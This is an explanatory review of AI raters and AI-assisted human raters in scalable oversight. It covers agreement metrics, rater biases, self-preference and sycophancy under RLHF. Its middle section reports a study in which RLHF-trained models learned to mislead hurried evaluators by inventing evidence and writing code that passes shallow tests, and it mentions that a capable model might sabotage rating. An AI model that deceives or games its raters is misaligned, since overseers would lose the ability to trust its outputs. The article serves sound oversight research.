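# AI raters and AI-assisted human raters in scalable oversight, and the biases they introduce

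## What raters do and how their errors are measured

A rater is a person or language model that judges what an AI system produces. For example, a person might pick the better of two chatbot replies, or a model might score thousands of summaries. The literature also calls raters "judges" or "graders". AI developers need raters because most of what a language model writes can't be checked automatically. A program can be run against tests, but no such test exists for a good summary or sound medical advice. For years, raters were mostly people. Developers now often use a second language model instead, which is called LLM-as-a-judge, or give the human rater a model as an assistant.

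Using AI raters and giving human raters AI assistance both fall under scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. (Some researchers prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean just covering many items.) Both practices introduce errors, because a model rater has its own biases and a person judges somewhat differently after seeing a model's verdict. Researchers have mostly measured these errors on models weaker than those of late 2026, so the definitions are less out of date than the individual numbers.

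### What the ratings are for

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, name three uses for ratings: training, evaluation and monitoring.

Ratings have the most influence in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of about 1.1 for A gives 75%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When a language model makes the comparisons instead of people, the method is called AI feedback. Ratings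 are also used in evaluation, which means scoring a finished model, for instance to compare it with a rival, and in monitoring, which means checking the outputs of a system already in use.

Careful human judgement is too slow and expensive for most of this work, and quick human judgement is often poor. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and showed them a model's argument for one of the answers. The readers were wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Model raters can now compete with human raters, and the one that Jain and colleagues built was more accurate overall than their paid human raters. Jain and colleagues still want people involved, partly because a capable model might sabotage the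 rating process, and partly because they expect that only people can confirm what people value.

Experiments on raters compare three arrangements: the model alone, the person alone, and the person with assistance. Experimenters score each verdict against a gold label, the verdict that the study treats as correct, which usually comes from experts or from slow, careful checking. Comparing the assisted person with the person alone shows whether the assistance helped. The model alone is a stricter baseline and easy to forget, because an assisted person can beat an unassisted one and still do worse than the assistant alone. Some assistants display only search results, while others add reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

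### Random error and bias

If a rater misjudges one answer in ten, the harm depends on whether the mistakes are random or biased. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, so taking the majority vote of several raters removes most of them. A bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction, such as favouring long answers, and voting doesn't remove it if the raters share it. When Jain and colleagues replaced individual human ratings with a majority vote of about five, accuracy rose from 75% to 81%. Presumably a good part of the remaining 19% was error that the raters had in common.

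Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared scattered and concentrated errors by corrupting the labels used to train two small reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B. The labels came from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. Wu first swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. Halving the average gap in score between better and worse answers took swaps in about 16% of pairs for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Wu then fixed the rate at 30% and varied which pairs were swapped. Swapping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, but swapping the most closely matched pairs nearly destroyed it, and DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all pairs were swapped at random (44%).

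The usual quality check, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, would miss much of this. With 10% of labels randomly swapped, that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Random error was also less neutral than textbooks suggest. As the labels approached pure noise, the reward model's scores increasingly tracked answer length.

Real raters are probably least reliable on close calls. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 online participants picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice, but on a fifth of the trials the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such swaps, and some wrote confident reasons for a choice they had not made. This suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar texts are weak, but the 91% is not an error rate, since labelling platforms do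 not normally swap raters' answers.

Model raters have this problem too. Wu ran a similar test on fifteen of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, by calmly telling each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some of these did so only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, the share of false attributions that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When explicitly pressured to change a correctly attributed choice, the typical model changed it about 91% of the time.

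### Agreement and accuracy

Gold labels cost money, so many studies instead report agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict. A typical claim is that a model rater agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Agreement is informative, but it does not measure accuracy, and it can make a rater look more or less accurate than it is.

If two people judge yes/no items and each independently errs on 10% of them, both are right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. A perfect rater would agree with each person on 90% of items, the ones that person gets right. A model can therefore agree with humans more often than they agree with each other, and the 82% figure does not limit how good a rater can be.

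A flawed rater can agree with a person more often than a perfect rater does. If the person gets 10 of 100 items wrong, and a model repeats eight of those mistakes and makes two of its own, both are right on 90 items. The model agrees with the person on 96% of the items (the 88 that both get right and the 8 that both get wrong), while a perfect rater agrees on only 90%.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that a model's agreement with a person is a lower bound on the model's accuracy if, on the items the person gets wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the person's wrong one. For yes/no items, agreement and accuracy both include the items that the person and the model both get right. They differ only on the person's mistakes, where agreement includes the errors the model repeats and accuracy includes the ones it avoids. In the 96% example,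 the model repeats eight out of ten of the person's mistakes, so the condition fails and agreement overstates accuracy by six points. Whether the condition holds for a given model rater has to be tested. There is some reason to doubt it, because language models train on human writing and often on human ratings, and could have learned common human mistakes from them.

Raw agreement has another defect. If nearly every item deserves a pass, two raters who pass almost everything without reading it will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

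κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 86% of items and each passes 80%. If they passed items at random at that rate, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. If each rater had passed only half of the items, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% would have given a kappa of 0.72. Kappas from datasets with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also counts mistakes that the raters share as agreement, because it corrects only for chance.

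A single kappa can also hide how a rater uses the scale. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, at first used another language model as one of its two annotators and later replaced it with a second person. On the yes/no question of whether a correction had taken place, kappa was 0.76 between the model annotator and the human and 0.68 between the two people, though with fifty judgements that gap could easily be noise. But the annotators had five labels to choose from, and the model annotator never used two of them. On the full scale, kappa was 0.42 with the model annotator and either 0.45 or 0.54 with the second person, since the paper gives both figures.

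### What changes when the rater sees an assistant's verdict

Assistance adds errors of its own, and the literature has several overlapping names for them. An example helps to distinguish them. A rater has to check the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887." The sentence is false, because construction began in 1887 and the tower opened in 1889. The assistant labels it accurate, with 90% confidence, and quotes a web page that mentions the tower and the year 1887.

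Anchoring is a pull toward a value or verdict seen beforehand. Without help, the rater would have put the chance that the sentence is true at 30%, but after seeing the 90%, she puts it at 60%. Automation bias means assuming that the machine's answer is right and neglecting evidence against it. One of the search results gives the date 1889, and she passes over it. Confirmation bias means seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. Now inclined to think the sentence true, she searches for "Eiffel Tower 1887", finds plenty of pages about the start of construction, and stops. In practice the three biases overlap, and it is impossible to tell from a wrong verdict alone which of them produced it.

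Over-reliance and under-reliance are easier to count because they describe outcomes rather than states of mind. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have alone, as when a rater who would have caught the wrong date unaided approves the sentence because the assistant did. If she would have approved it anyway, this is not over-reliance, even though both are wrong. Under-reliance means staying wrong when the assistant is right, as when it correctly flags the sentence and she still approves it.

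Nobody can observe the same person judging the same sentence for the first time both with and without help, so Jain and colleagues compare groups. To measure over-reliance, they test whether assisted raters err more often than unassisted raters on items the assistant got wrong. To measure under-reliance, they count how often assisted raters err on items the assistant got right. This second measure has no unassisted baseline, so every error counts as under-reliance, including those the assistant had no real chance of preventing. They also sort items by the assistant's final verdict, so an item counts as "assistant wrong" even when the evidence shown was sound and would have led a careful reader to the right answer.

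### When a model trains on biased ratings

A small bias matters more once a developer trains a model on the ratings, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well. Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard formula for an ideally trained model, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The odds of an endorsing answer then grow by a factor of e^(0.2β). If a model endorsed the mistake 20% of the time before training, it would do so about 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 10. (These percentages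 illustrate the formula and are not results from the paper.) If corrections earn the higher reward, training makes endorsement rarer instead. When Shapira and colleagues scored both kinds of answer with public reward models, endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made endorsement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

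Wen and colleagues tried in 2024 to detect this kind of effect with real people, and their experiment is often cited for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead. They distinguished between an output's correctness, a human evaluator's approval of it, and the automatic reward that stands in for the human during training. Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choices. Deepseek-Coder-7B solved programming problems from the APPS dataset.

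The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one imitated human verdicts on this sort of argument, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly write a couple of simple tests. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

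Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. (For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses the result, puts the change at −1.8 points.) The human verdicts changed a great deal:

| Setting | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
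| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than guessing. The evaluators put slightly more effort into the programs written after RLHF, spending more time on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests. The trained question-answering model cherry-picked or invented evidence more convincingly, and the trained programming model wrote harder-to-read code that could pass the evaluators' own tests while being wrong. The programming reward, a two-test check, shared some of the evaluators' errors. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. Scoring raters by their agreement with people would therefore rank this check above a rater that was always correct.

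It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary RLHF. For their December 2025 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they could not distinguish a correct answer from a well-argued wrong one. The language model saw only the opening of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and in those cases the model could only guess and argue well for its guess. Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information by design, since real raters also lack the time to read long sources, but the published paper does not mention this limit.

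Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setting with full passages, the newer Llama 3.1, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they truncated the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which seems sensitive to more than one detail of the setup.

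The criticism weakens the claim about causes more than it weakens the human data. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and Wen's evaluators did approve far more wrong outputs after training. It seems fair to keep the experiment as evidence that a model gets better at fooling hurried people when its reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are true. The experiment is a weak estimate of how badly a normal RLHF pipeline misleads its raters, even setting aside that 7-billion-parameter models are tiny by 2026 standards. The programming result is somewhat more reliable because the reward was at least based on running the code. But the training setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment.

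## Model graders compared with human experts

Wen's evaluators had only minutes for each answer. Physicians, instructors and other specialists who work from a scoring guide are a harder standard for a model rater. In most of the checks below, a good model agrees with a specialist about as often as a second specialist does, or slightly less often. That agreement means less when the specialists often disagree with each other, as they sometimes do.

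### Overall verdicts and scores

The comparison that popularised model raters appeared in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). GPT-4 and a group of people, mostly graduate students, separately picked the better of two chatbots' answers to the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger, so the 85% figure depends heavily on easy pairs.

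OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, is a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared pairs of work products, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing who or what had made them. OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict their preferences. It scored each verdict as 0 or 1 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the average gap between two verdicts. The grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. Flipping a coin would score 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the professionals' margin.

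Models from early 2026 come closer to experts when the answers are short and the scoring guide is detailed, but they still don't match them. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 answers from a university exam on the Linux command line. Three instructors graded every answer independently, and four models then graded the same answers with and without the instructors' rubric (the list of criteria and deductions). The main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers rather than inconsistency between raters. It was 0.949 among the instructors and 0.888 between their consensus and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro with the rubric. That model's typical error was 0.10 points on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25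 points, while two instructors typically differed by 0.028 points.

The true gap is probably a little wider than the difference between the two ICCs. A constant offset, such as grading everyone slightly too low, reduces the version of the ICC that Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues used for the instructors but not the version they used for the models. They also compared the models with the consensus of three people, which is less noisy than one person's grades and so easier to match.

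Supplying the rubric raised each model's ICC by between 0.05 and 0.07. That is more than the 0.044 that separated the best model from the worst once all of them had the rubric. Agreement also varied with the level of the task:

| Level of task (ICC, with rubric) | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM 5 | GPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading information | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.858 | 0.833 |
| Basic file changes | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.872 |
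| Pipelines and permissions | 0.880 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| System management | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.820 |

The abstract says that agreement declines consistently as tasks get harder, and the discussion recommends human review, or a mix of human and automated grading, for the upper two levels. The table doesn't really support a consistent decline. Gemini's agreement is almost flat, and Claude and GLM do worst on basic file changes, where GPT does best. The exam had only 16 questions, so each level has only a handful, and one awkward question could shift a whole row of the table.

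Even with the rubric, GPT 5.2 gave partial credit to answers that the instructors considered plainly right or wrong. It gave full marks to 381 answers and zero to 213, while the instructors on average gave full marks to 557 and zero to 350. The models also deducted marks when a filename differed from the one in the reference solution, even though the student had correctly created that file in an earlier question. Each prompt contained only one question, so the models didn't have the earlier answer. Some of the disagreement with the instructors therefore came from missing information, and a better prompt could presumably reduce it.

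### Single criteria

Many benchmarks now score an answer against a list of small criteria, each either met or not, and add up the points instead of relying on an overall verdict. This should make grading easier for a model, which only has to check whether, say, a reply told the patient to seek emergency care.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, includes the best-known check of this method. Physicians wrote the criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and GPT-4.1 decided whether each reply met them. Physicians also judged some of the same pairs of reply and criterion, and OpenAI scored GPT-4.1 and each physician against the other physicians' verdicts using macro F1. An F1 score for "met" combines the share of a rater's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that the rater finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "not met", so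 a rater can't score well by passing everything. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 and beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

Newer models, at least the cheaper ones, do not seem to do much better than this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, low-priced models on a sample of HealthBench criteria in September 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the physician majority on 79.6% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. These are accuracies and can't be compared directly with the F1 of 0.71. HealthBench is also a relatively favorable test for models because, as Rao and Callison-Burch note, its makers refined the criteria to suit their grader.

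*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with two oncology fellows as graders of answers to real questions from patients and relatives to a pancreatic cancer helpline. The fellows independently graded answers to 40 questions on 424 criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.518 between the fellows and averaged 0.528 between GPT-5 and each fellow. With each fellow in turn as the reference, GPT-5's F1 averaged 0.838, compared with 0.855 between the fellows. By these measures, GPT-5 grades about as well as an oncology fellow.

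Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, got what looks like a worse result. Their benchmark uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and their grader was Sabiá-4, a Portuguese-language model. Two people and Sabiá-4 each gave 200 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion:

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and human 2 | 94.5% | 0.82 |
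| Human 1 and Sabiá-4 | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Human 2 and Sabiá-4 | 87.0% | 0.64 |

Sabiá-4 falls clearly short of human agreement here, but its kappas are higher than the one at which GPT-5 matched the oncologists. Kappas from different datasets are only loosely comparable, but GPT-5 evidently matched the oncologists partly because they often disagreed with each other. If experts disagree because the criteria are vague, a model can match their level of agreement without being very good at the task.

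Santos and colleagues report that Sabiá-4 erred mostly by passing criteria that the humans failed. They consider leniency the better kind of error for a benchmark that ranks models, which is reasonable if the grader is equally lenient towards every model. Leniency would be more of a problem in training, because a model learns to repeat whatever earns an undeserved pass.

The published figures leave some doubt about the leniency, though. Agreement and kappa for all three pairs show how often each rater gave its more common verdict, but not whether that verdict was "pass" or "fail". If it was "pass", Sabiá-4 passed about 74% of the criteria and the humans about 84% and 79%, so the model was stricter than both. The model was more lenient only if the humans marked around four fifths of the criteria as failed. Even the weakest of the 21 models on the full benchmark met about 42% of the criteria,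 so either the validation sample was unusually hard or the reported direction of the errors is wrong.

How the criteria were developed also affects these results. Before finalizing PanCanBench, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 grade the same answers with each fellow's draft rubric. If the two scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a model rewrote the rubric. This makes the criteria clearer for everybody, but it also removes those that are difficult for models to apply. The reported agreement holds for criteria prepared this way, and a clinic that had GPT-5 grade with criteria it wrote itself might get lower agreement.

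Criteria also miss errors that nobody anticipated, such as Llama-3.1-8B describing a chemotherapy drug as a targeted therapy. To catch these, Zhao and colleagues built a separate check that split each answer into claims and counted a claim as false only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, rejected it. Compared with manual review of 100 answers, the check had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%. These error rates are low, but half of the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot.

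Small models can also do reasonably well. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, rate 118 test conversations with the website assistant of Westminster City Council in London. On six of seven dimensions, including relevance, fluency and refusals, they found no detectable difference between the model's ratings and the humans'. Their Bayes factors showed that the ratings were between 3.8 and 14.1 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the null result.

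Conciseness was the exception, with the model's odds of giving a higher score about a sixth of the humans'. The model favoured the middle of the conciseness scale and never used the lowest rating. Conciseness was also one of the two dimensions on which the humans agreed least.

The six good results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test only detects differences in the overall level of the ratings. A model that flagged as many refusals as the humans, but in different conversations, would pass. The test is sensible for a council that wants to know its average quality score, and Knights and colleagues then used the model on all 865 conversations. It would not be enough for deciding which conversations a person should look at.

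### Could a model replace one of the raters?

Most of these studies compare two agreement figures by eye. Two other tests are more formal and check whether a model could replace one member of a team of human raters without a noticeable difference. Neither test needs gold labels, so both are useful for essays and other material where experts don't agree on a single correct grade.

Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025. It requires at least three human raters and works on as few as 50 to 100 items:

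1. Set one human rater aside.
2. For every item, check whether the model's rating or the absent rater's rating is closer to those of the remaining humans. The closer one wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Compare the two shares of wins. The model may trail by a margin ε and still count as good enough, because it is cheaper. The recommended ε is 0.1 when the humans are crowdworkers and 0.15 when they are skilled. A significance test then checks that the result isn't luck.
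4. Repeat this for every human rater. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer to the group on 20 of 100 essays, the absent rater is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The model trails by 5 percentage points. With ε at 0.15, it passes if it trails by significantly less than 15 points, so it has a margin of 10. That margin narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level on 100 essays, but would reach it on 200 essays with the same proportions (before the correction for testing several raters). So a model can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and it passes more easily with more data. On nine of ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found at least one model that could replace human annotators. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old.

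The substitution test is simpler. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* to 631 short German essays by economics and medicine students, graded by two to five trained raters. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters. Alpha resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. Then they replaced one person's ratings with a model's and calculated alpha again. If alpha stayed the same or rose, the model passed for that rubric criterion.

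The study tested 15 open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, with many prompts. The essays were scored on 103 criteria across eight tasks, including a total score for each task. For 91 of the 103, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one human grader without lowering alpha. For 90 of them, at least one combination passed the alternative annotator test.

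That result depends heavily on counting a criterion as a success if at least one attempt worked. Baumartz and colleagues made 20,464 attempts, about 200 per criterion, and only 2,992 (14.6%) left agreement intact. A model and prompt picked at random from the study would therefore most likely make the group of raters agree less. On the alternative annotator test, 42% of combinations passed.

Choosing the best of many combinations also favors those that scored well by chance. Each task had between 48 and 122 essays, and the same essays were used both to find the best combination and to score it. Choosing the combination on half of the essays and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate, presumably below 91. Baumartz and colleagues call these best-case results and advise checking a model against human ratings for each task and criterion before using it.

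The test is also easy to pass when the human raters disagree. On whether an essay about energy saving reached a clear conclusion, their alpha was 0.035, barely above chance, largely because one rater graded differently from the others. Replacing that rater with almost any sensible grader raises alpha. Human agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 37 of the 103 criteria. Where the humans agreed perfectly, replacing one with a model could only keep alpha at 1 or lower it, and on one medical criterion it fell to 0 even with the best model.

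When Baumartz and colleagues replaced two humans with models at once, the number of criteria that passed rose from 89 to 93 in the main part of the study. This is weak evidence that the grading improved, because models tend to agree with one another, which makes a group with more of them look more reliable. Baumartz and colleagues also point out that alpha can rise because the model has replaced the only person who graded an essay correctly, or fall because the model is right and the humans are wrong.

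### The points that a critique raises

Free-text critiques are harder to score, because someone has to decide whether two comments make the same point. Liang and colleagues faced this problem in 2023 when they compared GPT-4's reviews of scientific papers with the original human reviews. They used about 3,100 papers from Nature journals and 1,700 from ICLR, a machine learning conference. GPT-4 reviewed each paper, then extracted a list of points from every review, including the human ones. Their pipeline then matched points between lists, rated the similarity of each match and discarded weak ones. People who checked samples of both steps found the matching good but less reliable than the extraction.

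For the Nature papers, about 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given human review, while two human reviewers overlapped by about 29%. For the ICLR papers, the figures were 39% and 35%. To check whether GPT-4's remarks were generic, Liang and colleagues shuffled its reviews among papers from the same journal. Before the shuffle, 58% of its points matched those of at least one of the paper's human reviewers. Afterwards, about 1% did.

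GPT-4 and human reviewers seem to agree more on major points than on minor ones, though the evidence is indirect because Liang and colleagues did not label comments by importance. They found that GPT-4 was more likely to include a point if several human reviewers had raised it, or if it appeared near the beginning of a human review, where reviewers tend to put their main concerns. GPT-4 also commented on the implications of the research much more often than people did, and on its novelty much less often.

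An overlap of 30% is a low standard, since it means two human reviewers mostly raise different points. The matching was also loose enough that a general request for more experiments could count as a match for a specific one. The study shows that GPT-4 could find many of the concerns people find, but a human review that shares none of GPT-4's points might still be better.

The rubric studies of 2026 give indirect evidence on whether models raise the points that experts consider important, because a rubric lists what a good answer should contain. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines and sample answers that the oncology fellows had received, and asked it to write rubrics. The tested models scored 17.9 percentage points higher on average with GPT-5's rubrics than with the fellows' rubrics, but their ranking stayed much the same. GPT-5 apparently tended to list things that models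 already say and left out some things that oncologists look for and models omit.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. In its system, a model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The model then writes an answer intended to satisfy every criterion, and a separate reviewer looks for what is still missing, which is added to the rubric as new criteria. Scores from the finished rubrics followed those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than scores from the best competing method. However, the comparison covers only how the rubrics rank answers, so two rubrics could align well and still contain different criteria.

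### Consistent graders and shared mistakes

A model can give a different verdict when it grades the same answer again. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore ran their grader three times on each criterion. When they compared rubrics with human preferences, they also ignored pairs of answers whose scores differed by 0.10 or less. Like a majority vote, these steps reduce random variation but don't correct a consistent misreading. They separately checked the grader's agreement with experts and found it high.

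In the German essay study, Baumartz and colleagues had some of their models grade every response five times with different random seeds, and on average the five sets of ratings agreed closely. Yet most combinations lowered agreement when they replaced a human. A consistent grader is useful because its errors are at least predictable, but consistency doesn't show that experts would agree with it.

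Using several different models looks like the obvious remedy, since a model from another company might not share the first one's misreadings. Rao and Callison-Burch found much less diversity than one would hope. Besides the three language models, they tested Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The judges rated 5,003 pairs of text and criterion from seven public benchmarks. Where the criteria used a graded scale, Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones:

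| Material | Between the judges | Judges and human label | One human and the other humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies on set topics (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
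| Replies in character (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On four of the six datasets with a human comparison, the automatic judges agreed with the human label at least as well as one human agreed with the other humans. By the standard MT-Bench used, they would count as human-level graders on those four. But on all seven datasets the judges agreed with each other more than with the humans, so asking a second model mostly confirms the first model's judgment.

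The pattern was strongest where Jev was wrong and most confident. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of those cases, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5% against an expected 47.9%. Using higher reasoning effort or more expensive models from the same three companies didn't change the conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which Jev decides the cases it is confident about and a language model decides the rest. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points.

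Some of the judges' shared disagreements with the human labels may not be mistakes. Each human label on a graded scale is an average of a few people's ratings, and for the learner essays almost half of these averages fell exactly between two levels before rounding. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than the people did. The human raters may have followed a convention that was not in the written criteria, such as starting from a generous middle score. If so, judges that applied the criteria as written would all appear to err in the same direction.

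Shared conventions wouldn't explain everything, and language models can match human ratings poorly. On HelpSteer2, giving every reply the same fixed ratings, without reading it, matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three language models matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. On the long answers, none of the judges was significantly more accurate than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the text.

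## Whether model raters favour their own answers

The automatic judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested made many of the same mistakes. A model rater may also make mistakes that favour only its own answers. Self-preference is a model rater's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It matters whenever a model judges its own work, for example when it revises its own drafts, supplies the AI feedback for its own training, or judges a benchmark in which it also competes. The paper that introduced MT-Bench raised the possibility in 2023. Later studies have attributed most of the measured effect to other causes, though some of it seems to be real.

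### The original finding

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-chat summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which, and chose the better one. In a separate test, it had to identify the summary it had written.

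The researchers made this comparison without human ratings by checking two judges against each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 apply the same standard to the same pairs of summaries, the share of votes GPT-4 gives itself and the share GPT-3.5 gives itself should add up to 100%. The sum was above 100% for every pair of models.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across the retrained versions, self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour text because they recognise it as their own, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove this.

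A sum above 100% shows that two judges have different standards, but not which is wrong. GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than Llama 2, so some of its votes for itself were presumably correct.

### Better answers or biased votes?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this objection on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+), where a program can check who is right. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers calculated two figures for each judge:

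legitimate share = votes for its own correct answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers / all cases where its own answer was wrong

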